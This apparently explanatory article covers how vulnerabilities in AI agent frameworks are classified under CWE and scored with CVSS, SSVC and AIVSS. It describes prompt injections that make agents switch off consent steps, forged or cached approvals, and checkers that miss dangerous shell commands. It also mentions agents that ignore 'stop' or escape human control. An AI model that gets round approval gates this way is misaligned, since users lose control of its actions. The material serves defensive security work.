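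A good test of a weakness class is whether it matches what the repair changed. The flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379, let a request skip the step where a human consents before the agent runs Python code. Amazon filed it under CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and the description in Amazon Web Services' *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) uses those words. But the repair did not change how the product builds its prompts. Earlier versions let any caller of the tool, including the model, turn off the consent step through a setting. Since version 0.8.5, the tool reads that setting only from an environment variable, so only the operator controls it.

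The mistake was to let the model's output determine whether the model needed permission. CWE-807, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", describes this much better than an entry about prompts does.

Amazon published four flaws in its agent products between 31 July and 25 August 2026, and the labels vary more than the mistakes do:

- On 31 July, AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) reported "incorrect authorization" in a Strands tool for web requests. Operators could restrict a credential to approved hosts, but the tool also let the model control its proxy setting.
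- On 3 August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) described a shell tool that let the model control the parameter for skipping human consent. OSV's *Prompt injection bypasses shell tool consent gate in Strands Agents Tools* (2026) gives its class as CWE-1427.
- On 4 August, AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reported "insufficient input validation" in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. A logged-in user could run an agent's tools without involving the model or the security controls around it.
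- On 25 August came CVE-2026-78379, with the wording of CWE-1427.

Three of the four have the same design fault, a tool parameter that the model could use to defeat one of the tool's own controls. One got a label about authorization and the other two got a label about prompts. A developer who reads CWE-1427 will look at how the product assembles prompts, while one who reads CWE-807 will look for other tools with a similar parameter. The Python tool was one of these, and Amazon fixed it three weeks after announcing the fix to the shell tool.

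### How CWE-356 came to cover approval gates

GCVE's *Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions* preserves the earlier version of CWE-356 under its old name. That version describes a user interface that gives no warning before the product does something unsafe on the user's behalf. The entry came from PLOVER and joined the third draft of CWE on 19 July 2006. Its six examples are CVEs numbered from 1999 to 2005. Three concern documents whose dangerous macros or functions ran without a warning. In another, an attacker could use a Windows shortcut file to get past an email program's warning about attachments.

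The entry's parent was CWE-221, "Information Loss or Omission", so MITRE treated a missing warning as a failure to give the user information they should have had.

On 24 December 2025, security researcher Eran Segal suggested that CWE better cover bypasses of human approval in AI systems. MITRE credits his suggestion for the changes to *CWE-356* in CWE 5.0, ten months later. The entry is now named "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". It covers a product that reaches a security-critical step that a human should authorize, but "does not properly consult with the human user or its proxy". Approval dialogs and policies set in advance count as proxies. MITRE also added "Human-in-the-Loop" and "HITL" as alternate terms.

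The parent also changed, which is probably the most important part of the revision. CWE-356 now belongs under CWE-285, "Improper Authorization", so the fault is a failure to get permission. An agent that prints "deleting the project folder" and deletes it a moment later has warned the user, so the old entry would hardly apply. The new one applies because the agent didn't wait for an answer.

Three of the new examples are AI products:

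- A development environment for a cloud service did not consult the human on some security-critical decisions. The agent could rewrite its own settings for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and this led to code execution. MITRE cites an article on the flaw from July 2026 by Nicole Fishbein and Segal himself.
- A coding tool trusted configuration that might have come from an attacker, and so skipped the dialog that asks whether to trust a project.
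- A coding tool ran plugins from an untrusted folder before it asked the user to approve them.

The only consequence MITRE still lists for CWE-356 is "Hide Activities", under non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did what). That fit reasonably well when the entry's parent was about lost information, but it badly understates the danger of an agent that acts without permission, as MITRE's own example of code execution shows. For CWE-1427, by contrast, MITRE lists unauthorized commands, reading and changing data, and gaining privileges.

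The only mitigation, also left over from 2006, is to warn users that a dangerous action may follow. A framework could do this and still run the command without waiting for approval. A more useful replacement would be GitHub's advice for PraisonAI, which is to tie each approval to the tool's arguments or else ask every time.

### The neighbouring classes

Several other entries come close to describing a failed approval gate. The table compares them with CWE-356.

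| Entry | Level | The flaw | Approval failure it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-356, Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action | Base | The product does not properly consult a human, or a policy, before a dangerous step | The gate should have asked and did not |
| CWE-862, Missing Authorization | Class | Nothing checks whether an action is permitted | One route to a tool has no check at all |
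| CWE-863, Incorrect Authorization | Class | A check runs but reaches the wrong result | The gate applies an approval too widely or accepts it from the wrong party |
| CWE-451, User Interface (UI) Misrepresentation of Critical Information | Class | The interface hides or misstates something important | The prompt misdescribes the action |
| CWE-807, Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision | Base | A protection depends on input that an attacker can change | The model can set the flag that skips approval |
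| CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | Base | The product runs with more rights than it needs | None alone, but it makes an unapproved action more harmful |
| CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure | Pillar | A defence is missing or inadequate | Any, which is why MITRE discourages it |
| CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | Base | The product does not sufficiently check a model's output against its policy | The framework acts on a tool call with no check |
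| CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Base | The product builds prompts so that the model cannot tell user input from developer instructions | None alone, but it can start the attack |

This list of approval failures includes CWE-250 because MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it, a phrase that people often apply to agents with too much power. An agent that holds an administrator's cloud key when it only needs to read one file has this weakness even if its approval gate works perfectly. A CNA should use CWE-250 when the fix is to remove rights from the agent, and one of the other classes in the list when the fix is to change the gate.

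CWE-1426, by contrast, is too broad, because it fits almost any failure. Every tool call is output from a generative model, so any control that lets a bad call through has, in a sense, failed to validate that output. The entry fits best when a framework passes the model's output to another program without checking it. When a check exists but is faulty, an entry that describes the fault in the check is more informative.

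MITRE limits the use of CWE-1427 much more than CNAs seem to realize. According to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a CNA should first make sure that the fault is in how the product generates its prompts. Under the same guidance, the CNA may need another entry for jailbreaking, or when the product took text from a third-party source it should not have trusted. The second case is the usual one for agents, which regularly read web pages and email.

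By mid-November 2026, CIRCL had counted 29 records with this class. One of the newest concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden instructions to a user who told it to ignore its rules. The class fits well because the user's text and the developer's instructions were in the same prompt. Another record concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, whose fault is in a function that finds documents. VulDB, the CNA, also assigned that record CWE-349, "Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data". CWE-349 is closer to the root cause when instructions arrive in a document.

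### The classes that real approval failures received

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework for building agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in ADK that let an attacker who could insert events into a session's history forge the user's confirmation of a tool. ADK did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Google classified the flaw as CWE-863 (Incorrect Authorization).

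In OpenClaw, an agent product, some channels treated an empty list of approvers as permission to approve, so anyone who knew the identifier of a pending request could settle it (GCVE, 2026). The record's title includes the phrase "improper authorization", but its class is CWE-183, "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs". CWE-863 would have been a better match, because the list was empty, not permissive, and the code misinterpreted it.

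Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, checks each shell command to decide whether the user must approve it. HiddenLayer's *AI Security Advisory* lists six flaws in this check, all published on 11 September 2026. In five of them, the checker misreads or ignores part of the command, such as where a file is or where the output will go. In the sixth, the product automatically approves 31 commands without checking which files they reach. The list gives no weakness class for any of the six flaws.

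| Record | Product | What went wrong | Class given | Does the new CWE-356 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-56074 | PraisonAI | One approval covered all later shell commands | CWE-863 | As the effect; CWE-863 is the cause |
| CVE-2026-56838 | PraisonAI | The streaming route skipped the check for dangerous tools | CWE-693, CWE-78, CWE-863 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Strands Agents Tools | A tool call could switch off the consent step | CWE-1427 | As the effect; CWE-807 is the cause |
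| CVE-2026-18236 | Google ADK | The framework accepted a forged confirmation | CWE-863 | No |
| CVE-2026-43574 | OpenClaw | An empty list of approvers let anyone approve | CWE-183 | No |
| CVE-2026-87983 to CVE-2026-87988 | Mistral Vibe | The checker did not see that a command needed approval | None in HiddenLayer's list | Yes |

All of these records predate CWE 5.0, so the CNAs can't be blamed for passing over an entry that was then about warnings. Even so, their choices are uneven. The PraisonAI streaming flaw has three classes. One is a pillar, and another, CWE-78, is about attackers inserting extra commands into a command line. This flaw didn't depend on inserted commands. The recipe openly declared the shell tool, and the streaming route never ran the check that would have refused it, so CWE-78 describes what an attacker might achieve afterwards rather than the flaw itself.

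### Which failures now fit CWE-356

The six Mistral Vibe flaws are the clearest fit. MITRE lists, as one cause of this weakness, a bug that stops a product from recognizing that it is about to do something dangerous that needs a human decision. All six flaws were bugs of this kind.

A CNA can also record the weakness that led to the missing prompt. In one of the six, the checker approved a command containing syntax it could not interpret, so no prompt appeared. CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely", covers that mistake. When one weakness leads to another, MITRE calls the sequence a chain. It uses chains in several of its examples for CWE-356 and notes that CWE-356 often results from another weakness. The more specific cause is worth recording because a checker that approves whatever it cannot interpret needs a different repair from one that does not check where output goes.

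The PraisonAI streaming flaw fits the class because the new description mentions proxies. The streaming route skipped a stored policy that refused dangerous tools by default, and no dialog box was involved. The fit would have been hard to argue under the old name, which mentioned only the user interface.

The right class for an earlier Mistral Vibe flaw is less certain. OSV's *Mistral Vibe < 2.23.3 Arbitrary Command Execution via git fsmonitor Hook* (2026) describes how the product would run a command from a malicious code repository's settings when started inside that repository. VulnCheck filed the flaw under CWE-829, which covers running functionality from an untrusted source. CWE-356 could also apply if the product was supposed to ask the user first, because the flaw closely resembles MITRE's example of the plugins that ran before the user could approve them.

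VulnCheck's choice of CWE-863 for PraisonAI's approval cache still looks right, because the framework compared only the tool's name when it should have compared the command. However, CWE-356 has an old precedent in CVE-2000-0517, one of its original examples, in which a product gave no warning about a certificate if the user had already accepted it for a different site. In both cases the software took consent to one thing and applied it to another. MITRE marked the certificate example as possibly the result of another weakness, and PraisonAI's flaw can be read the same way. A CNA listing only one entry should keep CWE-863, since it points the developer to the faulty comparison.

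Forged approvals do not fit this entry. Its name is about missing interaction, although "does not properly consult" could be stretched to include the ADK flaw. The obvious repair for missing interaction is to add a prompt, but an attacker who can forge one confirmation can also forge the next. The framework has to verify the answer, so CWE-863 is the better entry. CWE-345, "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity", is another candidate when the main fault is that the software never checked who sent the answer. The same reasoning applies to the PraisonAI workflow file that supplied its own approval.

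Misleading approval text belongs under CWE-451, which MITRE now lists as a peer of CWE-356. For example, if a dialog cuts off the dangerous end of a long command, the fault is in what the person saw. A class for missing approval does not fit, because the product asked and the person replied.

Whether the error is in the approval prompt or in the check can depend on what the supplier intended. If PraisonAI's developers had meant approval to last for the whole session, the panel's wording would have been wrong, and the class would have been CWE-451. GitHub's advisory recommends a narrower approval, so the error was in the check.

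### The AI view and its gaps

MITRE's AI Working Group is meant to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI, according to *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*. In April 2026, CWE version 4.20 added a view, CWE-1448, "Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products". A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience, and CNAs are not allowed to use its number as a weakness class.

The view held 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Four are specific to AI: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, CWE-1039 (recognition systems that altered images or sounds can fool) and CWE-1434 (model settings that produce too many errors). The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products, such as command injection, path traversal and CWE-862.

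The selection is poor for approval gates. It includes CWE-862 but leaves out CWE-863, the entry that VulnCheck and Google both chose for approval failures. It also leaves out CWE-451 and CWE-807. CWE-356 was missing before it was rewritten and seems to be missing still. MITRE places the revised entry in groups for user-interface problems and access control, but in neither of the two AI groups. A developer who starts with the AI view could therefore miss the one entry that has "Human-in-the-Loop" as an alternate name.

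In a note on research gaps in the view, MITRE says it still finds it hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them, partly because most recent research has concentrated on the attacks. It also doubts that the boundary between instructions and data, which AI researchers treat as fundamental, matters as much for CWE. CWE describes insecure behaviour, which may come from code, configuration or a model's training. MITRE thinks many reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

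The approval failures in the table support that last point. Each is a permission error that a programmer could have made in a banking system. The new element is that the check restricts a model, which may act on a stranger's instructions.

CWE 5.0 did little to extend the AI-specific part of the list. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces 16 new weaknesses, which brought the total to 956. MITRE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists each new relationship under both of the entries it connects, and it lists none under the group of AI-specific weaknesses. So none of the 16 joined that group, and probably none is specific to AI. The relationships of the group for general weaknesses in AI products did change, so that group may include one or more of the new entries. The new entry that MITRE's announcement describes at length, CWE-1461, concerns differences between a simulated hardware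 design and the finished circuit. The three new views in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* cover secure coding in Python, secure coding in Go, and industrial controllers.

The release did change how existing entries describe AI. MITRE can now link a weakness to a stage in an AI system's development, such as training or prompting. CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 already lists training as one stage where the weakness can enter, if the training does not account for malicious inputs.

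### Failures that still have no good class

Some frameworks have a second model review each action instead of asking the user. Suppose that this reviewer approves a command that wipes a database. CWE-356 hardly applies, because the command was reviewed before it ran. But it is unclear whether a reviewing model counts as a human's "proxy", since MITRE's examples of proxies are dialogs and pre-set policies. If it does, the framework complied; otherwise, every framework with a model as its only reviewer has the weakness, even when the model's decisions are correct.

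Each AI-specific entry covers part of the problem. CWE-1039 could apply if an attacker disguised the command to fool the reviewer, although the examples in its description are images and audio. CWE-1434 could apply if a badly chosen setting made the reviewer erratic. CWE-1426 describes the failure but doesn't indicate how to fix it. No entry specifically covers a reviewer that misjudges a plain command when its settings are sensible and no attacker is involved.

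Failures caused by user fatigue are harder to classify. An agent may ask for permission 200 times in a day, each time with an accurate description, and the user may approve the last hundred requests without reading them. Neither CWE-356 nor CWE-451 applies, because the user is asked each time and the descriptions are accurate. Asking more often, the standard remedy for CWE-356, would make the fatigue worse. If an attacker can flood the user with requests until one is approved, CWE-799, "Improper Control of Interaction Frequency", is a possible choice, because the product could have limited the requests. CWE has no comparable entry for a design that tires users through ordinary use.

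An agent can also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. It might read a customer list, summarize it, and post the summary to a site on its permission list. Each check would correctly allow its own step, but the system lacks a control that covers the steps in combination. CWE-841, "Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow", does not fit this case because it deals with steps that happen in the wrong order.

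Failures of stop functions and logs have weakness classes, though not always informative ones. If a stop button leaves a program running, CWE-404, "Improper Resource Shutdown or Release", is accurate, but the name understates the loss of control over an agent. CWE-778, "Insufficient Logging", suits an action that leaves no entry in the log, and CWE-117 suits an agent that can write false entries because the software does not clean the text it records. No class suits a model that continues after the user has typed "stop", and this failure usually has no CVE either.

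When no entry fits exactly, it is better for a CNA to choose an accurate broad entry over a narrow one that doesn't apply, and to explain the root cause in the description. Anyone can also propose a change to the list. Segal's suggestion about human approval appeared after ten months, in a revised entry with his name in its history.

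## Scoring severity with CVSS

After choosing a weakness class, a CNA usually rates the flaw's severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For agent safety controls, the score depends on several judgement calls that the CVSS guidance does not settle. The flaw in PraisonAI's approval cache, CVE-2026-56074, scores 5.5 out of 10 in version 3.1. It would score 8.8 under different judgements about how the attacker reaches the agent and what the attacker can then do.

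### The base metrics

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that helps security incident response teams. FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, but CNAs still publish version 3.1 scores, sometimes in the same record as version 4.0 scores.

Both versions start with base metrics, which describe the flaw itself and should be the same for every user. Some rate how easy the attack is, and others rate the harm it does. The table lists the value FIRST gives each rating in the 3.1 formula when scope is unchanged.

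| Metric | What the analyst rates | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 | Same ratings |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Same ratings, but only for evading security defences |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether the attack needs particular running conditions | Part of Attack Complexity | None, Present |
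| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 | Same ratings |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None, Passive, Active |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed | Removed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | The harm done | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Same ratings, given once for the vulnerable system and once for any others |

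The analyst assumes a reasonable worst case. Users of the product can then adjust the score with threat metrics, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and environmental metrics, which describe their own installation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) recommends the label "CVSS-B" for a score that uses only base metrics, the kind suppliers and databases typically publish. A score up to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or higher is critical.

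### Working out CVE-2026-56074 by hand

When the scope is unchanged, the version 3.1 formula has four steps:

- Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero however easy the attack is.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-56074* (2026) lists VulnCheck's ratings for the approval cache. The attack is local, has low complexity, needs no privileges and requires a user to do something. Its scope is unchanged, and it causes a high loss of confidentiality and no other harm. The calculation is then:

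- ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × 1 × 1 = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83
- Base score = 3.60 + 1.83 = 5.43, which rounds up to 5.5

*CVE-2026-56074* (2026), from Croatia's national response team CERT.hr, lists the same two components to one decimal place. If VulnCheck had rated the attack as needing no user interaction, exploitability would be 2.52 and the score 6.2.

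Differences this small mean little. FIRST built the 3.1 formula by having experts sort real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then adjusting the formula's numbers until its scores roughly matched those bands. It accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended band.

Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table of scores based on expert judgment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the metrics allow about 15 million combinations, which FIRST sorted into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups, and FIRST used their comparisons to rank the groups with Elo, the method that rates chess players from their results. Five of the more than 30 members of the CVSS working group then marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. To score a flaw, a calculator looks up the score for the flaw's group and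 subtracts a little for each metric that is less severe than the group's worst case. The approval cache flaw scores 6.8, at the top of the medium band.

### Why CVE-2026-56075 scores 8.8

In PraisonAI versions before 4.5.128, the chat interface overrode the administrator's approval setting, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-56075. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-56075* (2026) describes the attacker as a logged-in user who tells the agent to run shell commands. The product's list of forbidden commands was too weak to block those commands.

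OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-56075* (2026) reports that VulnCheck rated the flaw as exploitable over a network by someone with low privileges, without any action by another user. VulnCheck rated the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The exploitability subscore of 2.84 and impact subscore of 5.87 give a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8. The CVSS 4.0 score is 8.7.

Both flaws let an agent run shell commands that no human has reviewed, yet their CVSS 3.1 scores differ by 3.3 points. About 2.3 of those points come from the impact ratings. VulnCheck counted only stolen secrets for the approval cache, but also counted altered data and lost service for the overridden setting. This difference is hard to justify, because an attacker who can run any shell command can delete files as well as read keys, and the approval cache put no limit on which commands could follow the first. FIRST tells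 analysts to rate the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, which here would surely include changing files.

The remaining point comes from the attack vector. Exploiting the approval cache requires user interaction but no privileges, while exploiting the overridden setting requires low privileges but no user interaction. These two differences cancel exactly in the CVSS 3.1 formula.

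This table changes the ratings of the approval cache one at a time, and then changes two together.

| Change to CVE-2026-56074 | 3.1 score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 5.5 | Medium |
| High attack complexity | 4.7 | Medium |
| No user interaction | 6.2 | Medium |
| Changed scope | 6.3 | Medium |
| Network attack vector | 6.5 | Medium |
| High integrity and availability impact | 7.8 | High |
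| Network attack vector, with high integrity and availability impact | 8.8 | High |

The attack vector could be rated "network" because the attacker may be far away, but FIRST uses "local" when an attacker relies on a user to open a malicious document. A developer who points an agent at a poisoned file resembles that user. An agent that collects email by itself is closer to a network service.

PraisonAI's later approval-cache flaw, CVE-2026-60087, shows how much the impact rating depends on the tool that the approval check guards. The mistake was the same as in the earlier flaw, but VulnCheck described the harm as unreviewed file writes. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-60087* (2026) lists a high integrity impact, a low availability impact and no confidentiality impact. The CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9. Someone comparing the two records would see a data leak and a tampering flaw of similar severity, but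 the ratings wouldn't show that the same approval check had failed twice.

### Does a click on "approve" count as user interaction?

The attack on PraisonAI's approval cache can begin only after the user has approved one harmless command. Under CVSS 3.1, user interaction is required if a user must act before the exploit can work, so VulnCheck's rating of "required" is correct.

The choice is harder in version 4.0, which divides user interaction into passive and active. FIRST's examples of active interaction include accepting a prompt or security warning, which seems to describe an approval click. VulnCheck nevertheless chose passive, which FIRST defines as limited and involuntary interaction that does not require the user to subvert a protection. That choice is defensible because active interaction normally involves the attacker's payload, and the PraisonAI user approved a harmless command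 and never saw the malicious one. Active would be the better rating if a dialog displayed a command with its dangerous end cut off and the user approved it.

CVSS treats the need for a person's help as an obstacle to the attacker, and in version 3.1 it reduces exploitability by 27%. But when an approval prompt misleads people, the attacker exploits their consent. The flaw still gets a lower score than one that skips the prompt, even if nearly everyone who sees the prompt clicks "approve".

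A workable rule is to count a click as user interaction only if the attack needs it, so a click that the flaw removes doesn't count. Amazon scored CVE-2026-78379 this way. That flaw, in Strands Agents Tools, let a tool call switch off the consent step, so the person never saw a request for consent and Amazon rated user interaction as none.

VulnCheck instead rated user interaction as passive for a similar flaw, CVE-2026-77931, in MoviePilot, a media management program with a built-in agent. There too, the model could set a parameter that got a dangerous command past the tool's safety check. VulnCheck presumably chose this rating because a user must first give the agent a task that leads it to the planted text. Under FIRST's definition, a process that a user starts can count as interaction. The same reasoning would apply to many installations of Amazon's tools, so one of the two ratings is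 probably wrong unless the products run in very different ways.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model may follow planted text on one run and ignore it on the next, so an unreliable prompt injection seems to have high complexity.

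Version 4.0 separates two kinds of difficulty that version 3.1 combined. Attack complexity now covers only the work of getting past security defences, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts needed. Attack requirements cover conditions that arise from how the system runs. FIRST's example is a race condition, where an attack succeeds only if two events happen in the right order, so the attacker may have to try repeatedly. Random variation in a model's output is much more like a race condition than a defence, so an attack that depends on it is better rated as low complexity with attack requirements present.

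Attack complexity can reasonably be rated high if the developer trained the model to resist planted instructions, because an attacker who has to craft text to defeat that training is evading a defence. In principle, an attack could both require such text and succeed on only one run in five.

Many frameworks let users choose the model, and an attack may work on only some models. FIRST says that if an attack needs a specific configuration, the analyst should assume the system has it. The analyst should therefore assume the user has chosen a susceptible model, and record only the variation in the attack's results that remains with that model.

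Amazon's ratings for CVE-2026-78379, reproduced by CIRCL, fit this reading. Amazon rated attack complexity as high in version 3.1, but in version 4.0 it rated complexity as low and marked attack requirements as present. For MoviePilot, VulnCheck chose low complexity in both versions and no attack requirements in version 4.0, although that attack also depends on a model following planted text.

| Flaw | 3.1 score | 4.0 score |
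|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78379 (Strands Agents Tools) | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-77931 (MoviePilot) | 8.8 | 8.7 |

As a result, MoviePilot's flaw scores higher than the other flaw under version 3.1 but lower under version 4.0. A company that patches in order of score would start with a different product depending on which version it uses.

The choice also affects the score far more in CVSS 3.1 than in 4.0. Rating the Amazon flaw as low complexity would raise its 3.1 score from 8.1 to 9.8, but removing the attack requirement would raise its 4.0 score only from 9.2 to 9.3. Neither version lets an analyst record how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds on half of all runs gets the same rating as one that succeeds once in 500.

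### Where does the harm fall?

An agent does harm through its tools, which often act on other systems. CVSS 3.1 accounts for this with the Scope metric, which is set to "Changed" when the harm reaches something under a different security authority. FIRST's examples of a security authority include an operating system and a sandbox. CVSS 4.0 replaces Scope with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for "subsequent" systems.

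In a sandbox escape, the sandbox is fairly clearly the vulnerable system, and the computer around it is a subsequent system. These roles are harder to assign for a shell tool without a sandbox, because the tool is meant to act on the host computer.

Developers of ordinary software have the same difficulty. *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum discussion about the wiki software XWiki, concerns flaws that let someone control the server that runs the wiki. One contributor had previously treated harm to data inside the wiki as unchanged scope and harm to the rest of the server as changed scope. But XWiki already allows users with a special "programming right" to do anything on the server, so a flaw that reaches the server arguably crosses no boundary. The contributor also recognized the counterargument that a boundary does exist for users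 who lack this right.

An approval gate creates a similar boundary. PraisonAI's agent, for example, may use the shell only with consent. VulnCheck scored both PraisonAI flaws as harming the vulnerable system and no subsequent systems, which treats the agent and its host as one system. That is reasonable when the framework runs with the user's ordinary rights on the user's own machine.

It works less well for stolen keys. A cloud access key on a developer's laptop may open a company's whole customer database, which is a different system. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) advises people who score agent flaws to count every system the agent can reach through its tools and through other agents. A user can do this for a particular installation, but a supplier cannot know what keys its customers keep. The supplier should count the subsequent systems that the product reaches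 by design and leave the rest to each user's environmental metrics.

### What the base score leaves out

CVSS has no base metric for how much an agent does on its own. Two agents with the same broken safety control can therefore have identical base scores, even if one suggests a command every few minutes while a developer watches and the other runs thousands of commands overnight.

The CVSS base metrics also don't cover whether anyone can undo the harm. Deleting a folder can count as high integrity impact whether or not a backup exists. High confidentiality impact likewise covers both a leaked key that an engineer can revoke in a minute and leaked medical records that nobody can make private again.

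Some losses of oversight do fit the metrics. In version 4.0, integrity is affected if a user can deny having taken a critical action because the log is inadequate, so a flaw that lets an agent act without a log entry can get a score. An attacker who crashes a monitor affects its availability. A stop button that fails is harder to score. If the failure gives the attacker no new access, changes no data and leaves the service running, the analyst would rate all three impacts as none, and the 3.1 score would be zero. An analyst could argue for a high integrity rating because FIRST's definition includes "a complete loss of protection", though the examples that follow concern files an attacker can modify. Even with a score of zero, the flaw might qualify for a CVE as a violation of a security policy.

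CVSS also rates each flaw separately, while attacks on agents often combine several. A prompt injection may look minor if the approval gate would have stopped it, and a faulty gate may look minor if nobody can influence the model. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should better show how vulnerabilities combine.

Users can correct part of this with environmental metrics. Suppose a company runs the faulty version of PraisonAI with a live cloud key and rates confidentiality as highly important to that system. The CVSS 3.1 formula then multiplies the confidentiality value by 1.5, which raises the score for the approval cache flaw from 5.5 to 7.3. In version 4.0 the same rating has no effect, because the calculation assumes high importance by default.

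### Do the supplemental metrics help?

Version 4.0 also has optional metrics that suppliers can use to add context, but they don't change the score. They include Safety, Automatable and Recovery, whose names suggest that they might fill the gaps for agents.

The Safety metric covers physical injury, and a supplier marks it "present" if an exploit could predictably cause at least major injuries to one person. It would suit an agent that controls factory equipment, but it would not cover a coding agent that escapes all human control and deletes databases. Users can also include physical safety in the environmental metrics, where it does affect the score.

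The Automatable metric is "yes" if an attacker can reliably automate everything from finding targets to exploiting them. An agent's autonomy could make this easier, for example if the agent reads every incoming email without supervision, but the metric does not describe what the agent does after the attack succeeds.

The Recovery metric comes closest to measuring reversibility, but FIRST defines it in terms of a system's services. If an agent emails a secret to a stranger, the service stays up, so a rating of "automatic" would be technically correct even though nobody can reverse the loss.

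Suppliers may leave all these metrics blank, as Amazon did for CVE-2026-78379 and VulnCheck did for the MoviePilot flaw, so users may get no help from the metrics. Users would learn more from a sentence in the CVE description about what the agent could do unsupervised and whether anyone could undo it.

### SSVC: an action instead of a number

The US agency CISA uses another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The analyst answers four questions and follows a decision tree to one of four recommended actions. "Track" means the organization can fix the flaw on its normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for a faster fix and supervisors' attention. "Act" calls for a fix as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved.

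CISA adds its answers to the first three questions to many CVE records. For CVE-2026-78379 it did so 14 minutes after Amazon published the record:

- Exploitation: none, meaning that CISA knew of no attacks and no public exploit code
- Automatable: no
- Technical impact: total, meaning that an attacker can gain full control of the software

The fourth question is how much the organization's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system, so each organization has to answer it itself. Given CISA's answers to the other three questions, the result is Track if that dependence is low or medium and Track* if it is high. A flaw that CVSS 4.0 rates as critical can therefore wait for the normal update.

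CVE-2026-56075 has a lower CVSS 4.0 score but gets a more urgent result. The only difference in CISA's answers is that exploit code exists for this vulnerability, which moves the result to Track* for an organization with medium dependence and to Attend for one with high dependence. This is sensible because an attack that people can copy is more pressing than one that nobody has demonstrated.

The fourth question also lets an organization consider loss of oversight. A hospital whose agent can change prescriptions could answer "high" even if an attacker would see no confidential data. However, SSVC has no question about reversibility or success rate. CISA's answer on automation is also debatable for agents, because an attacker could place the same malicious text on hundreds of web pages and wait for agents to read it. If CISA had answered "yes" for the Amazon flaw, an organization with high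 dependence would have reached Attend.

### AIVSS: adding the agent to the score

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 was released on 19 March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion.

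The analyst rates ten properties of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. Two formulas follow:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default, arguing that AI can quickly turn a description of a flaw into an attack. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

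Take the company that runs the faulty PraisonAI with a live cloud key and lets it read incoming mail. Its agent might get these ratings:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | After one approval, it can act on live systems without a human |
| Tools | 1 | It has a shell |
| Natural language control | 1 | Text directly determines which tools it runs |
| Use of context | 0.5 | It acts on a narrow set of inputs, such as mail |
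| Unpredictable behaviour | 0.5 | Its output varies, within some limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs explain its decisions only in part |
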